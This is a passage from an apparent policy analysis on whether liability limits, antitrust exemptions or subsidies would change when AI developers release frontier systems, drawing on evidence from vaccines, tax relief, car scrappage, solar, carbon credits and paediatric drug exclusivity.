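In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 1984 two of the three companies supplying it in the United States stopped distributing it, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some later doses. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which generally requires families to take their claims to a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, before they can sue a manufacturer. The episode suggests that liability can drive firms away from a useful product. It is weaker evidence that the law restored supply, because there was no comparable country without the law, and shortages of several childhood vaccines returned in 2001, mostly for other reasons. The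 vaccine was also already on the market, so the episode is not direct evidence about when firms launch new products.

In a 1993 study, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Higher liability costs were associated with more research and development when costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent. They also examined the introduction of new products, which is closer to the release of an AI system than research spending is. But a firm can introduce more products without introducing any particular one sooner.

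In 2017, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared American states that had limited the liability of doctors and hospitals with states that hadn't, and found that the limits reduced patenting of medical devices. The decline was largest in fields where patients sue most often. One explanation is that doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer. A cap on AI developers' liability could similarly reduce their demand for safety tools that other companies sell.

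Their 2022 study of medical implants found the opposite effect from a sudden rise in liability. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for it. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patents for implants fell by about a third relative to those for other medical devices. Claims can therefore shift to suppliers when a firm cannot pay damages. If a small AI developer went bankrupt after a disaster, the people harmed might sue the company that had rented it computing power, and cloud providers might respond by refusing risky customers. That could delay a release more than the developer's own liability would.

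These studies give some support for limiting liability when it is high enough to drive firms out, but little otherwise. Patents can come years before a product, so they provide almost no evidence about a delay of weeks or months.

### What AI law offers so far

California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the early version would have given developers a defence against certain lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says these bodies would have certified that a developer exercised "heightened care".

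The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 doesn't contain that defence. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and developers can choose whether to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might delay a release by a few weeks to get this evidence, but it would be much more willing to wait if the audit ended its liability. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, so the law gives developers little reason to delay a release yet.

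Under SB 813, designated auditors may charge developers a market fee but can't accept one that depends on the result. The same rule would suit any conditional subsidy.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its system makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish the instructions that govern the system's behaviour and a model card describing its training, tests and limitations. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known faults. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

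The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis presents the bill as setting predictable standards that encourage safer development, not as granting blanket immunity. But the bill sets no minimum test score, and leading developers already publish much of the information it requires, so they would gain the protection largely without changing what they do. The bill also gives developers 30 days to update the documents after deploying a new version. A developer would therefore have some reason to present a new model as a new version of an old product, release it immediately and finish the paperwork later. The bill would have taken effect in December 2025, but a legislative tracker from AIP, a physics organisation, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

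An Illinois bill, SB 3444, covers much larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) says it would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). Anthropic instead backs SB 3261, which would require a published safety plan and make developers liable for some harms to children.

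Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposes the bill, says 90 percent of people his group polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability.

The Illinois protection is more worrying than the federal one because it applies where customers put the least pressure on developers to prevent harm. Trout argues that market forces already push firms to avoid small accidents and accidents that hurt their own customers. A law firm would soon stop paying for a system that invented court cases. If a system helped somebody attack a power station, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and damages would be one of the few ways to make the developer pay for the harm.

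Other bills would increase liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing further proposals after winning both chambers of Congress in November. If such a law covered only systems released after a certain date, developers would have a reason to release before then. They wouldn't have that reason if the law covered all harm after that date, regardless of when the system was released.

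### Permission to wait together

Relief from antitrust law could delay releases without any payment. The two developers in the example would agree to wait, because each does better if both test than if both release untested. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise to slow down could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing safe harbours for joint research only partly protect such agreements.

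Even if the two developers were permitted to make the agreement, a developer that broke it and released first would still gain 5.4. They would therefore also need a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it.

Antitrust officials mostly doubt that AI companies need an exemption to work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. The government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats could serve as a model for technical cooperation, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) almost exactly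 that question in November.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Senators tried to attach such an exemption to annual defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Shared warnings might lead a developer to postpone a launch, but an exemption for sharing information wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement among developers to delay releases.

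The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes antitrust relief to bring forward the release of open-weight models. To qualify, developers would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank hopes to win back users from Chinese developers, whose open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones.

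This would be a large change for a company that never publishes its weights. A developer that had to publish a version next year might also offer the original to customers sooner, to earn more from it before the free version competed with it. The schedule could conflict with the evaluation, because outside firms want dates they can plan around and evaluators need to be able to delay them. The Manhattan Institute itself thinks the range of models that are good enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

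The trade also works only if developers value the relief. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need an antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that believes this has little reason to give up its weights in exchange for a waiver, unless it also wants to agree with its competitors on the pace of development.

### The case for and against limits

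A limit on liability makes most sense when a developer bears the losses from a release but receives few of the gains. In the earlier case where a sound system brought other people large benefits, releasing immediately was slightly better for society than testing first, but the developer chose to test. A liability cap below about 21 would lead the developer to release immediately. Heyes describes this kind of argument as one market failure offsetting another, and thinks anyone who wants a cap should have to show that the two do offset each other.

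Even then, a payment might be better than a limit on liability. A payment of slightly more than 29.6, made only for releases this year, would get the same system released on the same day and leave injured people with their right to damages. The government would have to fund it, which is a disadvantage for a finance ministry, but the cost would be visible.

Supporters can also argue that clear rules help firms plan. A developer that doesn't know how courts will treat AI accidents may hold back a useful product while it waits for the first judgments. A safe harbour would end that wait, but a clear rule of full liability would also end it for developers that still wanted to release.

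A regulator can also stop nuclear operators from neglecting safety, which partly replaces the liability they no longer face. Heyes is sceptical of relying on the regulator. Frontier developers in the United States face no comparable licensing agency, so capping their liability would remove one of the few outside pressures to test before release.

A temporary liability cap for a young industry can last for decades. Congress expected Price-Anderson to last about ten years, but both chambers voted to renew it some 45 years later. If AI developers expected the same treatment, they would have little reason to rush a release before the cap expired or to prepare for full liability afterwards.

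## Evidence from investment, energy and carbon subsidies

Congress kept renewing the Price-Anderson cap, but many other subsidies have started and stopped on known dates, and economists have compared what firms and households did before, during and after them. A subsidy can lead to new activity, change when activity happens, or pay a windfall for activity that would have happened anyway. Several of the subsidies below did more than one. They paid for machinery, cars, solar panels and the destruction of industrial gases, so they are only analogies for a payment to an AI developer.

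### Three years of tax relief for equipment

American firms usually deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years. In 2002 Congress let them deduct 30 percent of the cost immediately, a tax break called bonus depreciation, and in 2003 it raised the share to 50 percent. The tax break ended on schedule at the end of 2004 and returned in 2008.

Bonus depreciation gives a firm its deductions sooner without increasing their total. If $z_0$ is the present value of the normal deductions on a dollar of equipment, and the firm can deduct a share $\theta$ immediately, the present value becomes

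$$z = \theta + (1-\theta)\,z_0.$$

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives the example of a firm that buys computers for $1 million. With 50 percent bonus depreciation, the firm pays $140,000 less tax in the first year but more tax later, so the present value of its tax savings rises by only $20,000, or 2 percent of the price. The bonus is worth more for long-lived equipment such as telephone lines, because the normal deductions come later and their present value per dollar invested, $z_0$, is lower.

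A temporary subsidy of a few percent can still have a large effect if buyers can easily change when they buy. Suppose a firm will need a machine next year and can get a 5 percent subsidy only this year. If the machine loses 2 percent of its value a year and the interest rate is 2 percent, buying early costs the firm about 4 percent of the price, even if the machine stands idle until next year, so the firm saves money by buying now. If the machine loses 25 percent of its value a year, buying early costs about 27 percent, and the firm waits.

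*Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) models this reasoning and tests it on 36 types of equipment and buildings. House and Shapiro used data from 1965 to 2000 to forecast how much firms would have invested in each type without the bonus, then compared the forecasts with actual investment. Investment rose most in the types that gained most from the bonus. For each percent that the bonus took off the cost, firms bought roughly 6 to 14 percent more. The 50 percent bonus was worth nearly 5 percent of the price of the longest-lived equipment that qualified, which implies that firms bought about 30 to 70 percent more of it.

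Zwick and Mahon used the tax returns of more than 120,000 firms to compare industries that mostly buy long-lived equipment with industries that mostly buy short-lived equipment. They estimate that the tax relief raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to ineligible investment, by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. Buildings didn't qualify, and the relief had no detectable effect on investment in them, which makes it less likely that the favoured industries were growing faster for other reasons.

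Congress wanted the relief to "accelerate purchases of equipment", but neither study clearly shows how many of the purchases firms would otherwise have made later. If firms had brought many purchases forward, investment should have fallen in the next few years. Zwick and Mahon looked for such a fall two years after each change in the relief and estimated one about a fifth as large as the immediate increase. The margin of error includes both no fall and a fall about half as large as the increase. They conclude that firms brought forward only a limited amount of investment.

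House and Shapiro's theory suggests that this test could miss much of the investment that firms moved forward. A firm that buys a machine in 2004 instead of 2012 invests less in 2012, and across many firms these reductions are spread thinly over many years. The data from after the relief ended are also inconclusive. Investment in the favoured types didn't clearly return to normal in 2005 and 2006, perhaps because some long projects had until January 2006 to qualify and small firms kept a similar relief. Bonus depreciation very probably raised investment while it lasted, but an unknown part of the increase was investment moved forward from later years.

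The tax relief affected investment before it became law. The president signed the bill in March 2002, but it covered equipment installed after 11 September 2001, and investment in the favoured types of equipment was already rising in late 2001. Legislators usually backdate tax relief because firms would otherwise postpone purchases while the bill was debated. A government that planned to pay for tested AI systems could also backdate its payments, so that developers would not hold tested systems back until the law passed. It would then make windfall payments for any qualifying systems released in the meantime.

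The relief stopped encouraging some new projects before it legally expired. House and Shapiro point out that a project that took more than a year to build couldn't qualify if the firm began it in 2004. Similarly, if developers needed a year to train and test an AI system, a subsidy with a deadline would stop encouraging new projects a year before it expired. In its last year it would only affect systems that were already under way.

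### One month of car vouchers

The American car-scrappage scheme of 2009, known as Cash for Clunkers, mostly moved purchases by a few months. From 24 July to 24 August, the government paid dealers $3,500 to $4,500 for each old, inefficient vehicle that a customer traded in for a more efficient new one. Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared 957 American cities that differed in how many qualifying old cars they had relative to their usual car sales.

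Mian and Sufi estimate that people bought about 360,000 cars in July and August that they wouldn't otherwise have bought in those months. The published version (2012) gives 370,000. Afterwards, people in cities with many old cars bought fewer new ones than people in other cities, and by March 2010 almost all of the increase had been reversed. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, had expected the reversal to take five years.

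The government spent $2.85 billion on vouchers for 677,842 cars. If 360,000 of the purchases were extra, the vouchers were a windfall for the other 318,000 buyers, or 47 percent, who would have bought a car in the same two months anyway. Most of the 360,000 would have bought a car by the following spring, so the government spent about $7,900 for each purchase it moved forward, although the average voucher was $4,209.

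The 47 percent estimate of the windfall share assumes that the scheme had no effect on sales in the cities with the fewest old cars. If it raised sales there too, the windfall share was smaller. The estimate for June 2010 is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval is consistent with about two-fifths of the initial increase having lasted, although Mian and Sufi could rule out that all of it did.

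Subsidies for cars and equipment may have had different results because the buyers differed. Many people who own an old car will replace it soon, and few buy a second one because of a voucher. A firm can respond to cheaper equipment by adding to what it already has. Releasing a finished AI system is closer to replacing an old car, because the developer intends to release it anyway and can do so only once. A payment for releases within a short period would therefore mostly change the month of release, and developers that had already planned to release in that period would get a windfall.

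### Building before a deadline

American wind-farm developers have repeatedly hurried to finish projects before a federal tax credit expired. Under the 2012 rules, a wind farm had to be operating by the end of that year to qualify. Developers completed about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2012 and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013, although Congress renewed the credit at the start of that year.

The earlier rush explains only part of the fall in 2013. A wind farm takes more than a year to plan and build, and many developers hadn't started new projects in 2012 because they expected the credit to lapse. The deadline brought some projects forward, while uncertainty about the renewal delayed others. Comparing the two years alone can't separate these effects.

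When Congress renewed the credit, it required developers to start construction by the deadline rather than finish it. Under the tax authorities' rules, a developer could count as having started once it had spent 5 percent of the project's cost, so it could secure the credit long before it had built much. Under both requirements, firms shifted the timing of whichever step earned the credit. In July 2025 Congress set a new deadline, under which most wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027. The Treasury then withdrew the 5 percent option for all but small solar projects.

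### Solar buyers and money promised for later

In Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, the government encouraged households to install solar panels mainly by promising payments for the electricity the panels would produce. At first, a household received €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. The government cut the rate for new owners several times, usually with a few months' notice, and by the end of 2012 a new owner received €90 per megawatt-hour for ten years.

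De Groote and Verboven (2018), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, use these changes to study when households bought solar panels. Few bought them before 2009, although panels were already profitable at normal interest rates. Households may have undervalued the future payments or been waiting for cheaper panels. Waiting would have made sense, since the price of a typical system fell from €21,700 in May 2009 to €8,800 at the end of 2012. But installations jumped just before each announced subsidy cut, because a household that missed the deadline would get the lower rate for the whole life of its contract.

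The cuts certainly affected the timing of purchases, as the temporary relief for equipment did. The programme as a whole probably also led to many new purchases, unlike the car vouchers, because 8.3 percent of households had panels by the end of 2012, a high share compared with other countries. That comparison is weaker evidence than the jumps before each cut, because other countries differed in more than their subsidies.

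The two economists modelled each household's choice between buying now and waiting, and estimated how much households value future payments. Households behaved as if they faced a real interest rate of 15 percent, when the market rate was about 3 percent. At 15 percent, a payment of €100 in five years is worth about €50 today, compared with €86 at 3 percent. Over the whole programme, households were willing to pay only about €0.50 upfront for benefits with a market value of €1.

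According to De Groote and Verboven, the government could have got the same result for €1.9 billion less, about half the cost, by paying households when they installed the panels. They draw the same conclusion about upfront payments in the published version (De Groote and Verboven, 2019).

Households may have been impatient, or they may not have trusted the government to pay for 20 years. De Groote and Verboven can't tell these explanations apart. Some mistrust would have been reasonable. Owners used the electricity grid for free at first, but in July 2015 the grid operators introduced a yearly fee of €92 per kilowatt, or €368 for a typical system.

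The difference matters for a payment that rewards an AI developer for waiting, because the government would want to pay only after the developer had waited. If the developer doubted that it would be paid, the government would have to promise more, as with a payment that might never become law. A bank or court could hold the money from the start and release it when the wait was over, which would remove much of the doubt but wouldn't help a developer that needed the money sooner.

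Buyers may delay a purchase if they expect a subsidy to rise, which is the opposite of the problem with announced cuts. In 2022 Ashley Langer and Derek Lemoine studied how California should change its solar subsidies over time. A government could start with a low subsidy, which is enough for the keenest buyers, and raise it later to attract everyone else. Improving technology is a reason to lower the subsidy over time instead, because buyers need less help as panels get cheaper. They found that the best subsidy would rise over time, but that the government would have to spend about five times as much if households foresaw the improvements and the higher subsidies.

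A subsidy program can cost more when buyers foresee an increase in the subsidy. For example, one buyer may need a subsidy of 2 to act, and another may need 10. If neither expects the increase, the government can offer 2 this year and 10 next year, spending 12 in total. But if the first buyer expects it and loses only 3 by waiting a year, that buyer will wait for the 10 unless the government offers at least 7 now, which raises the total to 17. A developer with a tested AI system might likewise wait for a higher payment.

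### Paying people who would have acted anyway

In 2014 Judson Boomhower and Lucas Davis found a way to estimate windfall payments in a Mexican programme that helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. The size of the subsidy depended on a household's past electricity use and changed abruptly at certain levels. Households just above and just below such a level were otherwise very similar, so a difference in how many took part was probably due to the difference in the subsidy.

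Larger subsidies attracted more households, but most participants would have taken part for a much smaller subsidy. The results also imply that about half would have bought the efficient appliance with no subsidy. This second finding is less certain than the first because households at each threshold were choosing between two subsidy amounts, so the no-subsidy estimate is extrapolated beyond the amounts they were offered.

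If half the recipients would have made the replacement anyway, each additional replacement costs the government twice the subsidy. The car-scrappage scheme had a similar share of such recipients, although many households in both schemes presumably had little money to spare. The share could easily be higher for safety tests at frontier developers, which already run many of these tests and can afford them.

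The Mexican method would also be difficult to use on those developers, because it needs many recipients close to each threshold and there are too few frontier developers. It might work for a grant to small firms that use AI or build safety tools, which are much more numerous. The grant amount would have to change at a fixed number of employees, and firms would have to be unable to choose which side of that threshold they were on.

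### Producing more of the problem

Firms can often adjust the investment they report to fit a subsidy's rules. A separate American tax rule lets smaller firms deduct the full cost of their equipment immediately, up to a yearly limit. Zwick and Mahon found 5 to 15 times as many firms reporting investment within $250 of the limit as they would have expected. When Congress raised the limit, the cluster moved to the new one. Some firms may have changed what they bought, and others only what they reported on their tax forms.

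A poorly chosen condition on a subsidy can do a lot of harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, industrial plants in Russia could earn tradable credits by destroying HFC-23 and SF₆, two waste gases that warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying the gases cost far less than the credits were worth. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showed that every such project in Russia raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more gas could earn it more credits.

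Suppose that producing an extra unit of waste gas costs a plant $2, destroying it costs $1 and the credit pays $10. The plant makes $7 by producing the gas and then destroying it. This does nothing for the climate, and it does harm if the buyer uses the credit as permission to emit something else. A plant that expects credits to start next year also has a reason to postpone an improvement that would reduce its waste gas.

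Paying AI developers for each flaw they found and repaired would create the same kind of incentive. A developer could send an early, careless version to the testers, collect money for the repairs and still release the system on the date it had planned. Paying for a reduction in risk would have a similar weakness if the reduction were measured from the developer's own untested system. Paying for reaching a fixed standard would be safer, because a developer would earn nothing extra by starting with a worse system.

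Schneider and Kollmuss studied all of these Russian projects rather than a few scandalous plants. But the projects were unusually easy to abuse, because the operators controlled how much waste they produced and the credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying it. A safety grant that covered only part of the cost of a repair wouldn't make it profitable to create flaws.

### Which firms respond to tax relief and grants?

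In Zwick and Mahon's study, small firms responded 95 percent more strongly to bonus depreciation than big firms did. Firms with little cash responded about two and a half times as strongly as firms with plenty. Firms responded only when the relief reduced their tax bill immediately. Those with tax losses could save their deductions for later years, but didn't invest more because of them.

This fits how households in De Groote and Verboven's study treated promised payments, though the reasons may differ. A firm short of cash can have good reason to value money today very highly, because it may not be able to borrow for its next project. A tax deduction in five years is then of little use to it, even if it fully trusts the government.

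Frontier developers are among the largest buyers of equipment in the world, and at least one, Anthropic, has an enormous amount of cash. Tax relief for safety work would therefore probably change their plans less than the tax relief in these studies changed the average firm's. If a developer had no taxable profit, a deduction might not change its plans at all. A credit that the government paid out in cash would be more likely to change them.

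Research subsidies show a similar pattern. In 2008 the British government raised the size limit for firms claiming its more generous tax relief for research and development. A 2023 study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors compared firms just below and just above the new limit. The firms that qualified did more research and obtained more patents. The effects lasted for up to seven years, so the firms probably had not just done the same research sooner. Other firms working on similar technologies also obtained more patents.

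Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of US Department of Energy grants used the department's rankings of applicants to compare small firms that narrowly won an early-stage grant of about $150,000 with firms that narrowly missed one. Winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. The effects were strongest for firms that had trouble raising money. Howell concludes that the grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes, not by convincing investors that the winners were good.

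Neither study measures launch dates. Revenue is a closer proxy than patents, because a firm usually needs a product before it has sales. But a firm could earn more after a grant because it launched sooner, launched a better product, or launched a product it otherwise wouldn't have, and these explanations have different implications for timing.

For AI, these results offer more support for grants to small makers of safety tools than for grants to frontier developers. A start-up that can't afford to build a better testing tool might build one with a $150,000 grant. The tool could affect a frontier developer's release date, as research from the Alignment Project might. The British evidence that research spreads to other firms makes this more plausible, but it also suggests that some of the benefit could help rivals' work on capabilities.

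### From many buyers to a few rivals

The table sets each subsidy beside the AI payment it most resembles.

| Subsidy | Main effect | Most similar AI payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus depreciation | New investment, with an unknown part moved from later years | Faster tax deductions for safety equipment |
| Car vouchers | About half moved by months, about half windfall | Payment for releases during a short period |
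| Wind credit with a deadline | Projects moved, and others delayed by doubt about renewal | Payment for release by a set date |
| Flemish solar payments | Probably many new purchases, with rushes before each cut | Yearly payments promised after a release |
| Mexican appliance subsidies | About half windfall | Grant for a standard safety test |
| Credits for waste gas | More waste gas | Payment for each flaw repaired |
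| British and US research support | New research at smaller firms | Grants to makers of safety tools |

The results about deadlines apply best to frontier AI releases, because almost any buyer or firm can work out whether qualifying in time costs less than the subsidy is worth. Car buyers, wind developers and Flemish households all acted on this comparison.

The effect of a subsidy on the timing of an AI release is much harder to estimate. A household that buys a car in August instead of February gets much the same car, but a developer that releases a system a year early may give up the test that would have found a flaw. In the earlier example, a developer without rivals needed a payment of 29.6 to release a year early, while one whose rival released immediately needed only 2.4 to wait a year. No single estimate of how strongly firms respond to subsidies, such as the 6 to 14 percent in House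 and Shapiro's study, could describe both cases.

Rivalry between AI developers also makes the kind of comparison used in these studies less reliable. One household's solar panels don't take customers from its neighbour, so economists can use people who received less help to estimate what the others would have done without the extra help. Suppose a grant makes one AI developer wait three months longer to release a system, and its rival, now under less pressure, waits two months longer as well. Comparing the two would show an effect of one month, although the grant delayed both releases. If the rival instead released two months sooner to take advantage of the gap, the comparison would show five months. Even the equipment and car studies had a milder form of this problem, and they caution that they can't measure effects on the whole economy.

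Scarce supplies could also weaken a subsidy. In House and Shapiro's model, a temporary subsidy makes buyers all want the same goods at once, which raises the full cost of new equipment by about as much as the subsidy lowers it. They found no rise in market prices, but their price data were too noisy to detect a rise of 5 percent or less. Frontier developers already compete for a limited number of chips. If a government subsidised chips for safety research for one year, part of the money might go to chip suppliers through higher prices, and developers would then do less extra safety work than the budget would cover at current prices.

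Paying an AI developer that was going to wait anyway would cost taxpayers money, as the car scheme's windfall payments did. If a payment's deadline persuaded a developer to skip its test, it would also harm people outside the company. A government that is unsure how developers will respond therefore has more reason to avoid payments with release deadlines than to avoid windfalls, unless an early release would bring the public large benefits.

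## Evidence from medicines

Medicines are more comparable to AI than cars or solar panels are. A few large firms compete to develop a new drug, safety tests are slow and expensive, outsiders can see when the drug enters the market, and the first firm to enter often keeps a large share of sales. Governments have rewarded drug firms for extra tests and offered them faster reviews, and some drug firms have paid rivals to delay entering the market.

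The comparison fails in one important respect, because a firm can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, whereas most frontier AI systems need no government approval. In the earlier example, competition led two developers to release untested systems. Competition can make a drug firm run its trials faster, but the firm still has to run them. Subsidies for medicines therefore mostly affect tests that the law doesn't require, the length of the official review and the arrival of cheaper copies. A drug also stays the same for decades, so its maker can wait years for a reward that would come too late for an AI system.

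### Paying for tests in children

For a long time, only about a quarter of the drugs on the American market had enough data on children to support instructions for treating them. In 1994 the FDA encouraged firms to do more studies, with little result. In 1997 Congress offered firms six more months of protection from generic copies of a drug if they carried out the studies in children that the FDA requested. A firm earns the extension even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children, so it has no financial reason to hope for an easy test.

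The reward led to a lot of new testing. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, count more than 300 studies in the first decade. They report that of 59 drugs with results from 2002 to 2004, 12 turned out not to be effective in children, nine got new safety information and five got new doses. A drug for depression and anxiety received a warning about suicidal behaviour.

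But the government paid far more than it needed to for many of these studies. Li and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine of the drugs and found that the median firm gained $134 million after tax and trial costs. The table shows the length of extension that would have covered trial costs for four of the drugs, assuming that every extra month brings in the same income.

| Drug for | Cost of trials after tax | Income from six extra months | Extension needed to break even |
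|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9 million | $514.8 million | 2 to 3 days |
| High blood pressure | $10.4 million | $51.3 million | 5 weeks |
| Attention deficit disorder | $30.1 million | $99.7 million | 8 weeks |
| Bacterial infection | $13.2 million | $4.3 million | 18 months |

Eight of the nine firms would have broken even with an extension of less than two months, but the ninth lost money even with six. The sample overstates the typical return, because five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of all the drugs firms studied in those years. Li and colleagues also left out some costs, such as making a liquid version for small children. They warn that a shorter extension might end studies of drugs with small markets, including some that matter a lot for children.

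A later study by Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* reports the study's figures as a median trial cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government might fund such studies directly instead.

The reward for studying a drug in children is poorly matched to the work because its value depends on the drug's total sales, which come mostly from adults. In *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy*, Olson and Yin (2018) found that firms were more likely to study drugs with large sales, but found little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made a study more likely. An AI subsidy worth a fixed percentage of a system's revenue would have the same weakness. It would pay most for testing the best-selling systems, which aren't necessarily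 the most dangerous and whose developers can most easily afford the tests.

### When firms ran the tests

Olson and Yin also found that firms preferred to study older drugs, which had less patent life left. An earlier conference abstract of this work, *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, reports that firms prioritized drugs whose patents would expire within five years, and suggests that the scheme may have delayed data on newer and more important drugs.

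The delay makes financial sense because the six extra months come at the end of a drug's protection whether the firm runs the trials early or late. Suppose the trials cost $10 million and the protection has 12 years left. At the 8 percent discount rate that Li and colleagues use, postponing the trials for eight years reduces their cost in today's money to $5.4 million and leaves the reward unchanged. Waiting also lets the firm learn whether the drug will still sell well enough to make the extension valuable. This is the option value of waiting again, except that here the firm sells the product while it postpones the test.

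The law limits the postponement. Under *21 U.S.C. § 355a Pediatric Studies of Drugs*, a firm gets no extension if the FDA's decision that it has earned one comes less than nine months before the protection expires. Firms can still wait many years. In *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, Sarpatwari and colleagues looked at four drugs whose firms earned their extensions between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved the drugs. Trials in children with cancer are slow to recruit patients, so the firms may not have chosen all of this delay.

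The same problem could arise with AI if payments for safety tests don't specify when the tests must happen. A developer could release its system, sell it for most of its commercial life and run the test shortly before the offer ended. Reducing the payment for each month between release and testing would give the developer a reason to test sooner, and paying only for tests done before release would rule out the problem.

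The scheme delayed generic copies by six months but did not pay firms to launch their own drugs earlier or later. Patients and insurers paid for the delay through higher prices. A government that rewarded an AI developer with a period of protection from competitors would likewise change when that developer's rivals released their systems.

Some of the extensions also reward studies that another law already requires. RAPS's *Study finds substantial revenues for cancer drugs* describes an FDA draft guidance that would end this practice. Ending a windfall shouldn't reduce research, but most commenters on the draft said that firms would do fewer studies. That may be right if firms currently add voluntary studies to the compulsory ones to earn the extension, but many of the commenters would lose money under the change.

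### Paying with a faster review

Congress has also rewarded firms with faster reviews. A firm that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected or rare diseases can receive a priority review voucher, which it may use for a different drug. The voucher cuts the FDA's review of that second drug from about 12 months to about six, according to BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded in Narrowly Passed Spending*. The firm can also sell the voucher, and buyers have paid between about $67 million and $350 million.

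A voucher's effect on the second drug can determine which firm reaches a market first. In 2014 Sanofi and Regeneron paid $67.5 million for a voucher that BioMarin had earned with a treatment for a rare childhood disease. They used it to speed up the FDA's review of Praluent, a cholesterol drug with a large adult market. Amgen had applied first for approval of a competing drug, Repatha, but because of the voucher the FDA approved Praluent in July 2015, about a month before Repatha.

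A similar reward for AI developers might be priority in government testing. A developer that earned it with one safe system could use it to release its next system sooner, and its rivals might hurry in response. According to *Strategic Research and Development Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, faster approval lets firms earn profits sooner but also intensifies competition, which reduces each firm's profit. Which effect is larger depends on how much competition there already is.

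It is much less clear that vouchers bring forward the drugs they are meant to encourage. In 2019 Thomas Hwang and colleagues examined the vouchers for rare diseases in children. They found no change in how many new drugs started or completed clinical testing, although drugs moved from the first to the second phase of trials at a higher rate. Firms may have given existing projects more attention, but this isn't evidence that finished drugs arrived sooner.

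The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar view in 2020. The few studies it found showed little or no effect on drug development. All seven firms it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. Firms that benefit from a programme have a reason to praise it, so these answers probably overstate the vouchers' effect.

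Some vouchers were windfalls. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that other countries had used for years. The company sold the voucher for $125 million. The reward may have brought the drug to the American market, where few people need it, but it came too late to affect the drug's invention. In 2017 Congress began requiring at least one new clinical study for tropical disease vouchers. An AI subsidy meant to pay for new safety work, not old test results, would need a similar rule.

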